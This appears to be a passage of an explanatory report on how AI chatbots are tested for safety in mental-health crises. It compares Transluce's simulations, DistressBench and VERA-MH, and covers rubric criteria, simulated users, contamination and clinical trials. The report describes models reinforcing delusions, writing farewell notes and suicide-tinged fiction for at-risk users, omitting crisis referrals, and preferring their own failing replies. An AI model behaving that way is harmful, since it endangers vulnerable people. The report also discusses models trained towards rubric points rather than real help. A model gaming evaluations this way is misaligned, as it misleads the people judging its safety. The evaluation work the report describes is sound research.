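Transluce published that evaluation on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users and 77 model variants, some of which were different configurations of the same model. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and were released between May 2024 and July 2026. If every variant was tested with every user, each pairing had about four conversations.

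More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that the judges looked for. Clinicians understand well how seven of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation.

Newer models did much better on the clear-cut behaviours. Transluce found almost no cases in which they endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often. They also reinforced delusions and mania far less:

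| Models | Conversations in which the model reinforced delusions or mania |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 69% to 82% |
| The newest models | about 2% to 36%, depending on the model |

The fall is too large to be due to chance. But among the newest models, the worst still reinforced delusions about 18 times as often as the best. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary users.

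Many of the remaining problems occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Newer models still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user. In the few cases where they still gave practical help with preparing for death, they often helped write farewell notes to relatives.

These requests are hard because the same words can come from people in different situations. A novelist may need a convincing farewell letter for a character, and a hospice patient may want help saying goodbye to her children. Refusing them would be unkind and protect nobody. In an invented example, though, a user spends ten messages describing his divorce and his empty flat, then asks for a story about a divorced man's last evening. A considerate friend would ask how he was doing before helping with the story. Axios quotes Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's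 chief scientist, as saying that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for the friend, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

Newer models more often combine help and harm in one reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement, because older models were more likely to produce the harmful part alone. But a test that only checks whether a reply mentions a crisis line will pass some of these mixed replies when it should fail them. Transluce avoids this problem by scoring each behaviour separately.

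### The consumer app and the API

Most evaluators test models through the API because they can run thousands of conversations automatically, but most people use an app, which may add its own instructions, filters and warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the difference.

Transluce found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer chatbots than through the API. The banners can help, but they don't change the model's reply. For other researchers, the finding is useful because it suggests that API tests are a reasonable guide to what the model writes in the app. It is less reassuring for users, who might assume that the app has extra safeguards against unsafe replies.

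An adversarial audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that consumer products can add real protection, and that ChatGPT's app tested safer than its API. This is compatible with Transluce's findings, because a filter can detect and block an openly harmful request, but many of the failures Transluce found look like ordinary practical tasks, which contain little for a filter to detect.

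The API can also be worse than the app for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's replies. In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, probably because of a filter in front of the model. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations where the user's agitation was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those in the suicide planning category. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to reach the model had installed the filter, and they warned that people using the consumer app might never encounter it.

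In its comparison over time, Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because they are no longer available in their developers' apps. The results for those models may therefore differ from what users experienced in 2024 and 2025.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

VERA-MH focuses on suicide risk. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed it and worked with clinicians and academics to write a single rubric based on good practice in managing that risk. Each simulated user has a set level of risk and a particular way of disclosing it. One might say outright that she wants to die, while another drops a hint and changes the subject. A model that responds only to plain statements would do badly with the second user.

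The judge for VERA-MH agrees well with clinicians. Bentley's validation study found agreement of 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus, both corrected for chance. As with *K-Bench*, comparing the judge with a consensus slightly favours the judge, but both figures are high for such a difficult subject.

*DistressBench*, published in October 2026, falls between a fixed prompt and a full simulation. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest. The tested model writes every reply, but the user's messages don't change in response. Three AI judges vote on whether the final reply meets each criterion in that conversation's rubric.

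Scale AI tested 25 models, three times each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model got 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, which shows that the criteria are possible to satisfy, though the clinicians could see the rubric while they worked. The scores differ sharply by type of behaviour:

| What the reply has to do | Median model | Best model |
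|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contain no harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that the AI is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are very good at avoiding harm but much less good at responding usefully to a crisis. The AI model that drafted the rubrics had to include a disclaimer criterion every time, but clinicians later cut these criteria to about 5% of the total weight, so the bottom row matters less than it seems to.

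In the benchmark's best-known result, models often recognised a crisis but left out part of the referral. Out of 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources in 12,824, or 35.3%. The rate was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked last. On a smaller sample, the overall rate was 38.0% by clinicians' verdicts and 38.6% by the judges', so the judges' scoring does not explain the gap between recognition and referral.

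Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. That is stronger than the evidence supports. When Scale AI read 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion, it found this:

| What the model offered | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
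| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Together, the two results mean that a model that had recognised a crisis offered no route to human help in only about 2% of conversations (5.5% of 35.3%). In most of the other failures, it named a crisis line or emergency service at some point, but its guidance was incomplete or too general to meet the clinicians' criteria. That can still be a serious failing in an emergency, because the missing part may be the step that keeps the person safe that night.

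Models also scored about the same when the situation was more urgent, with 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for those already acting on a plan. Clinicians would presumably expect a clear difference between the two.

### Whether a referral is always the right reply

Rewarding a referral assumes that the user needs one. Nearly every clinician would agree that a user in an emergency does, but the need is less obvious in some of the other conversations in *DistressBench*, which include grief, loneliness and fear of death. After clinicians edited the rubrics, 714 of the 718 still had at least one criterion about resources. The drafting model had included one in every draft, and clinicians could delete it but rarely did, so the near-universal requirement reflects both the template and their judgment.

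Suppose a widower writes that the evenings are unbearable and that he sometimes wonders what the point is. In a good reply, the chatbot might ask what he means before giving him a crisis line number. If he answers that he would never hurt himself but misses having someone to cook for, a crisis line is probably the wrong suggestion, and a bereavement group may be much better. But leaving out the number is risky, because the conversation may end before he answers. People who have called crisis lines many times may also take a number offered on its own as a dismissal.

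Models sometimes take the same view as the widower's defender would. Scale AI showed 22 models unlabeled pairs of replies. In each pair, the model had written one reply, which failed a criterion, and a clinician had written the other, which met it. The models usually preferred their own. When the missing item was a crisis resource, 39.4% of their written justifications included an explicit argument that leaving it out was right. This is weak evidence that the clinicians were wrong, because part of the preference was for a familiar style. Models chose the better-scoring reply 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, compared with 10.4% when a clinician had. Scale AI leaves open whose judgment is correct, since only clinical evidence could settle it.

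There is a similar dispute about what a model should do after giving the referral. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking, while four other models rarely or never did. Continuing could help the user feel supported until a person can take over, but because a model can do little to protect anyone, it may be safer for it to stop and firmly direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis service. Sentio concluded that nobody yet knows which approach reduces risk, so a rubric that rewards either one is based partly on a guess.

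### Why the tests disagree

Transluce reported in August 2026 that chatbots had become much safer in a crisis, while Scale AI reported in October that they fall well short. The results are mostly consistent, given what each test measures.

| Test | The user's side | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | An AI model playing one of 157 users | 14 helpful and harmful behaviours |
| *MINDEVAL* | An AI model playing a therapy patient | Five general qualities of the therapy, out of 6 |
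| VERA-MH | An AI model with a set level of suicide risk | Safe and unsafe handling of that risk |
| *DistressBench* | A script by clinicians, usually one or three messages | The final reply, against criteria for that conversation |

Transluce's main result compares current models with older ones, while Scale AI's compares them with a list of everything clinicians wanted. A model can therefore do far better than GPT-4o and still miss items on Scale AI's list. Both also checked whether models encourage suicide or give harmful advice, and found that current models rarely do.

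The same conversation can pass or fail depending on how failure is defined. In an invented example, a woman's first message says that she doesn't want to be here any more. The model asks whether she is safe and gives her a crisis line. By her third message she is calmer and asks how to get through the night, and the model helps her plan the next few hours without repeating the number. A judge who reads the whole exchange would credit the referral, but the model fails that criterion under the final-reply rule in *DistressBench*. In the sample of conversations with a missed resource, 21% of those with several turns included a route to help earlier but not at the end.

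Scale AI grades only the final reply because that is the one the user is left with. This makes sense if the danger has grown since the first message, but less so if a phone number the model gave two replies earlier is still on the screen. Counting all of the model's replies would mark a further 13.5% of criteria as met.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Axios reported that models in Mpathic's tests struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. The same models, scored by the same judge, will therefore do better on a test where users state their risk explicitly than on one where they hint at it. *MINDEVAL* simulates patients who come for therapy, so a model can be safe and still score 3 because its therapy is unengaging.

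In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 (71.6% to 69.4%) because it returned far fewer blank replies. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1's replies scored slightly lower (72.6% to 74.9%). A study that reached the two models through another route, without the filter, might have ranked Fable 5 higher.

The most convincing findings are those that hold across different methods. *DistressBench* cites independent research that also found models better at recognising suicide risk than at acting on it, using different conversations, a different rubric and a different judge. Transluce and SIM-VAIL both found newer models safer than older ones. A claim that one model is the safest overall would be much harder to defend, because each test covers different situations.

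### How far to trust a simulated user

The weaknesses of synthetic conversations, such as tidy writing and early disclosure, can get worse over 20 turns. Developers train AI models to be cooperative, so a model playing the user may be too cooperative. It may thank the chatbot, accept a breathing exercise and say it feels better by message six, when a real person might have sworn at the chatbot or repeated the same complaint for an hour. This would make the tested model look more effective than it is.

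A simulated user can also drift out of its role during a long exchange. It may start offering advice or stop showing the delusion it was meant to portray. It also never closes the app, falls asleep or comes back three days later in a different mood, as a real user might.

Simulated users can also make a test too hard. If the persona requires the simulated user to hold on to a delusion whatever happens, even an excellent reply can't shift it. The model gets no credit for a reply that might have worked on a real person, and it has to resist the delusion for longer than it would with many real people.

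Researchers have tried several ways to catch these problems. The anonymised data that Transluce got from OpenAI and Anthropic is probably the strongest check because it lets researchers compare simulated users with real chatbot users. But it is weak evidence about Google's users, and two companies can't represent all eight developers in the evaluation.

For VERA-MH, clinicians rated both how realistic the simulated users seemed and how safely the chatbots behaved. Clinicians can notice unrealistic behaviour that a comparison of vocabulary would miss, such as a suicidal user who calms down too easily. But they mostly know how people talk to clinicians, and people may be blunter with a chatbot.

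In ImpactBench, the simulated user pursues a hidden objective over many turns. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the user's messages include typing errors and autocorrect mistakes. These make the messages look more authentic, but they are easier to imitate than other features of real messages. *DIAL* is more ambitious. It uses a second model to classify messages as simulated or real, and trains the simulated user to write messages that are harder to classify correctly. This method can pick up differences that nobody thought to list, provided the developers have enough real conversations to train on.

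The scripts in *DistressBench* avoid most of these problems because clinicians wrote every word, but the user can't react to the model's replies. If the model asks, "Are you alone right now?", the next message may ignore the question. Scale AI checked 18 conversations with four models each and required at least 90% of the user's messages to remain plausible after the new replies. The scripts passed, though this is easier with three messages than with thirty.

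Scripts also can't show whether a reply helped. On average, the models scored 68.5% in conversations with several turns and 74.2% in those with one. Scale AI doesn't conclude from this that models get worse as a conversation goes on, because the longer conversations may be harder or have more demanding rubrics. A fair comparison would need the same user, problem and criteria at turn 1 and turn 30, which requires a simulated user who can stay in character that long.

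## What a score shows about safety in real use

A high score on MentalHealthBench shows that a model's replies met many of the criteria that experts set. To conclude from the score that people who talk to the model end up better off, we also have to assume that the criteria describe good care, that the model behaves in the product as it did in the test, and that better replies improve people's lives.

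OpenAI seems to claim much less than this. According to DoNews, it stresses that the benchmark cannot replace professional medical care.

### Whether the criteria describe good care

A test has "construct validity" if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper about language model benchmarks, recommends that test makers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify their claim that they did. Defining good mental health care is already hard because care is more than a series of replies. A good therapist notices that a client has stopped mentioning her friends, remembers that breathing exercises made her panic in March, and calls when she misses an appointment. A handful of criteria about one conversation can cover only a small part of this.

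Grading conversations against criteria is still a much better test of safety in real use than asking exam questions. Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues point out in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* that high exam scores don't predict how models handle open-ended clinical situations, where communication and judgement matter as much as facts.

Experts can also notice differences that a test of facts would miss. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, give an example from an established test of how people respond to suicidal clients, in which experts scored replies from −3 to +3. A client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. In one reply, the helper says they are a professional who has learned to be objective and invites the client to go ahead. In the other, the helper reflects back the client's fear that people would be shocked. The experts gave the first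 reply an average of −2.14 and the second +2.14, although neither contains a factual mistake or dangerous advice.

But some of the harms that worry researchers don't appear in a chatbot's replies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers. Of these, 32 were general discussions without new data, which together named 22 types of harm. Data security and privacy came up most often, in 13 papers, followed by false information and bias, in 12 each. A chatbot's replies could all earn full marks even if the company sold what the user had told it.

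One of the 32 papers warned that a service might suddenly shut down and leave dependent users without support. This happened with Soulmate, a companion chatbot. Researchers interviewed 58 of its users after it closed, and the users compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Emotional dependence is similarly hard to detect in a test conversation, because each reply may be kind and sensible even if the user is harmed by spending every evening with the chatbot for a year.

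### OpenAI's two roles

OpenAI made the test and also makes some of the models it tests. This could matter if the grader is biased, which is probably one of the easier problems to check. It could also matter in OpenAI's decisions about which subjects to include, how many emergencies to include, which experts to invite and when to publish.

These decisions can favour OpenAI without anyone being dishonest. Its staff spent much of 2025 working on psychosis and mania, self-harm and emotional reliance. They might naturally consider those subjects the most important and give them plenty of space in a test, and their models would do well because of the earlier work. A company that had spent the same year on eating disorders might do worse on OpenAI's test than on one it had written itself.

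Releasing the benchmark openly fixes much of this. Outsiders can read the criteria, rerun the test, replace the grader and change the weights. They can also build new tests from it, as happened with HealthBench. Dwyer and colleagues had criticised HealthBench for having only a few conversations about mental health, most of them scored by clinicians from other fields. *HealthBench-Psych* later picked out the 610 mental health conversations in HealthBench and published the exact screening instructions so that others could dispute the selection.

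When a developer releases a test openly, outsiders still can't see which conversations it tried and dropped, or which results it decided not to publish. Open release also doesn't remove the developer's head start, since it knows what is in the test months before its competitors do and could improve its models on those points before the first results come out.

An outside evaluator avoids most of these problems. Transluce doesn't sell a chatbot, and it released the transcripts of its simulated conversations along with over a million of its judges' results. Readers can therefore look up the reply behind a bad score, which is far more useful than having only the questions. Transluce still depended on the companies for access and user data.

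### Contamination and training towards the rubric

Publishing a benchmark makes it easier to cheat on, even by accident. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text. If that text includes the test conversations and their rubrics, a model may learn them, which would raise its score without benefiting users. Flathers and colleagues give this problem, called contamination, as one reason to distrust scores on medical exams, whose questions leak online.

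A model's ranking can change if a small part of the test was in its training data. Suppose a model scores 60 on conversations it wasn't trained on and 95 on those it was. If it was trained on a tenth of the test, its overall score is 63.5. The extra 3.5 points are about twice the gap between first and fifth place in *HealthBench-Psych*.

The usual protection is to keep some conversations private, as a held-out set, and compare each model's scores on the public and private conversations. Suppose model A scores 70 on the public conversations and 58 on the private ones, while model B scores 66 and 63. Harder private conversations could explain why both models did worse, but they wouldn't easily explain why A lost 12 points and B lost only 3, so A has probably seen some of the public conversations.

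Held-out conversations don't stay private forever, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's API has to send them to that developer, who might keep them. If the test's maker also competes in it, someone else should hold the private set or write a new one.

Training towards the rubric is a different problem, because a developer can do it without using any of the test conversations. It isn't always bad. If clinicians give points for asking caregivers how they are coping, and a developer trains its model to ask, caregivers are better off and the higher score reflects a real improvement.

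Training against the rubrics goes wrong when the model learns a habit that earns points whether or not it helps the user. Suppose suggesting a support group nearly always earns points. The model may then suggest one to a student who only wants help wording an email to her tutor. A held-out set would probably not reveal this habit, because the same experts would have written its rubrics in the same way. A better check would be to use a test written by a different panel, or to show clinicians whole replies without a rubric and ask which one they would want a client to receive.

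Dwyer and colleagues designed their ratings so that developers could use them to train models, since some common training methods need pairs of better and worse replies. That seems a good use of experts' time, but a developer that has trained a model on those pairs can no longer offer the model's score on them as evidence that it is safe.

### From the tested model to the product

A score applies to one version of a model with particular settings. Transluce found that replies in the consumer apps were generally about as safe as those from the API, but many apps also show a banner with crisis resources, which a test of replies doesn't cover. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on the website of the app veisund, mentions a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

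Diel and colleagues note that simulated tests typically open a new chat, whereas real users often have existing accounts, old conversations and personal settings that can change the replies. In an invented example, a man has told a chatbot for months that his family is plotting against him, and the app has stored this. When he asks whether he should go to his sister's wedding, the reply may draw on that history. In a test that opens a new chat, the same question would look like ordinary family trouble.

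Many people use a model through another company's product, which adds instructions and filters. Flathers and colleagues describe Tessa, a chatbot that the US organisation NEDA ran for people with eating disorders. Tessa originally chose from fixed replies, which made it limited but predictable. Someone then upgraded it to use generative AI, allegedly without telling the researchers involved, and it gave diet content to its users. A good benchmark score for the underlying model wouldn't have ruled this out, because a model can behave very differently once it is built into a product.

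Even an accurate score goes out of date. Developers update their models so often that Flathers and colleagues recommend repeating an assessment every three months.

### Whether better replies improve people's lives

The step from a score to safety in real use has the least evidence. Diel and colleagues found 29 studies of the risks of using chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of them, researchers gave models simulated messages and judged the replies, which is roughly what MentalHealthBench does. Only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

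The 18 studies show that models can give harmful replies, but not how often real users get them or what happens next. A user may follow bad advice or ignore it. The only survey among the 29 suggested that harmful content was uncommon for regular users. Nobody knows how often most of the 22 types of harm occur, and Diel and colleagues write that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched".

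This gap in the evidence does not show that chatbots are harmless. The review's search ended in November 2025, so it misses the newest models. The review also left out research that was mainly about benefits, and it included studies without grading their quality.

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people can easily mislead. Heavy users tend to be lonelier and more depressed, which might be because chatbots harm them or because unhappy people look for company. A study in the review measured 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 people, the way researchers told participants to use a chatbot had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use it more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that at least part of the pattern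 comes from differences in who becomes a heavy user.

### What trials of chatbots have found

Trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to something else, but few good trials have tested chatbots based on large language models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 160 studies from 2020 to 2024. Only 16% of the studies of these chatbots tested whether people's symptoms improved, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, a later review of systems built for mental health, found 21 studies and also judged most of the interventions to be at an early stage.

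The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. SmarterArticles reports that Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those who used Therabot, depression symptoms fell by about 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%.

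The Therabot group improved a lot, but Therabot didn't necessarily cause all of the improvement. People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. If depression had fallen by 20% in the waiting-list group, for instance, Therabot could account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points. Being on a waiting list can also discourage people, which makes any treatment compared with it look better. Clinicians supervised the conversations and could step in, and the public can't download Therabot, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when somebody uses ChatGPT alone.

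Combining many trials gives smaller effects, as the three analyses in the table show. The figures are improvements relative to the comparison group, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's symptoms vary.

| Analysis | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues (2026), according to SmarterArticles | 0.31 (38 trials, 7,401 people) | 0.28 (34 trials, 7,621 people) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 0.40 (10 studies, 1,301 people) | 0.03, not significant (8 studies, 1,161 people) |
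| An analysis of 18 studies, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 0.26 | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.31 means the average person with a chatbot ended up better off than about 62% of the comparison group. If chatbots had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The benefit is modest but useful for something so cheap. All three analyses found that chatbots help somewhat with depression, but their results for anxiety differ, possibly because they cover different trials and different kinds of chatbot. The 18 studies date from 2016 to 2024, so some tested systems much older than today's.

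The true effects may be smaller still. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues included, 35 had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot and reported their own symptoms. There were also signs that researchers had left disappointing results on depression unpublished. SmarterArticles mentions a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later.

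Some newer trials use more demanding comparisons. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial that gave 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either an AI therapy app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both groups got some help, so the comparison is closer to the choice people actually have.

But even a perfect trial of this kind would only show that a chatbot is better than a workbook or a waiting list. To find out whether a model scoring ten points higher on MentalHealthBench helps people more, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring model and compare how they are doing some months later.

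*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a design quite close to this, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in the assessments. With about 62 people in each group, this pilot study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Two good chatbots probably differ by much less, and detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people in each group.

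Rare harms are even harder to study in a trial. If a serious event happened to one in 1,000 people using the worse model and one in 2,000 using the better one, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group. It would also be wrong to give a suicidal person a model that researchers expect to be more dangerous. Tests with simulated users will therefore probably remain the main evidence for emergencies. Developers have much less excuse for not running trials for everyday stress, where the risks are low and there are many users.

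### Adding other kinds of evidence

Flathers and colleagues propose using benchmarks as one part of a wider assessment that a clinic could start immediately. It has three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical profile | Whether the product is fit for use in health care | Data storage, privacy law, who made it, price |
| Healthcare knowledge | Whether it knows the facts and its own limits | Benchmarks, messages about suicide, asking if it is a licensed therapist |
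| Clinical reasoning | How it makes decisions | Examining its decisions and the reasoning behind them |

Some checks take only minutes. A clinic can ask the chatbot whether it stores conversations, then read the company's privacy policy. If the chatbot's answer doesn't match the policy, something is wrong with the product, however well the model scores. MentalHealthBench mostly provides evidence about the second layer. It may also provide some about the third, since a reply can reveal poor judgement, but it provides none about the first.

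Dwyer and colleagues have turned this approach into a public website, MindBench.ai, in partnership with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large US organisation for patients and families. They kept 48 of the 105 questions that the team already used to assess mental health apps and added 59 about AI, such as how a product handles its memory of conversations. Each answer is yes, no or a number, so that people can compare products. The site also profiles how a chatbot tends to talk.

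MindBench.ai tests clinical skill with items like the one about the client with terrible thoughts. The model rates each possible reply, and the site compares its ratings with the experts'. The site also collects the model's reasoning, because a model can be right for the wrong reason and then fail in an unfamiliar case. This is a useful addition, but recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The site is most useful for questions like privacy, where a user can act on a plain answer.

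Neither MindBench.ai nor MentalHealthBench tracks how users are doing over time. Diel and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence: benchmarks, studies of patients using a chatbot, and trials of clinical effects. In their review of harms, they found three studies in the second tier and none in the third.

Regulators could require more, but Dwyer and colleagues note that most mental health apps have avoided regulation by calling themselves wellness tools, and that companies offering AI therapy are doing the same. Some US states have begun with a narrower requirement, and Moen counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol, a set procedure for when a user seems to be in danger. It isn't clear whether a benchmark score would count as evidence under either law. Even if it did, the score would cover only the model's replies, while a protocol also depends on the rest of the product, including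 whether the crisis banner appears.
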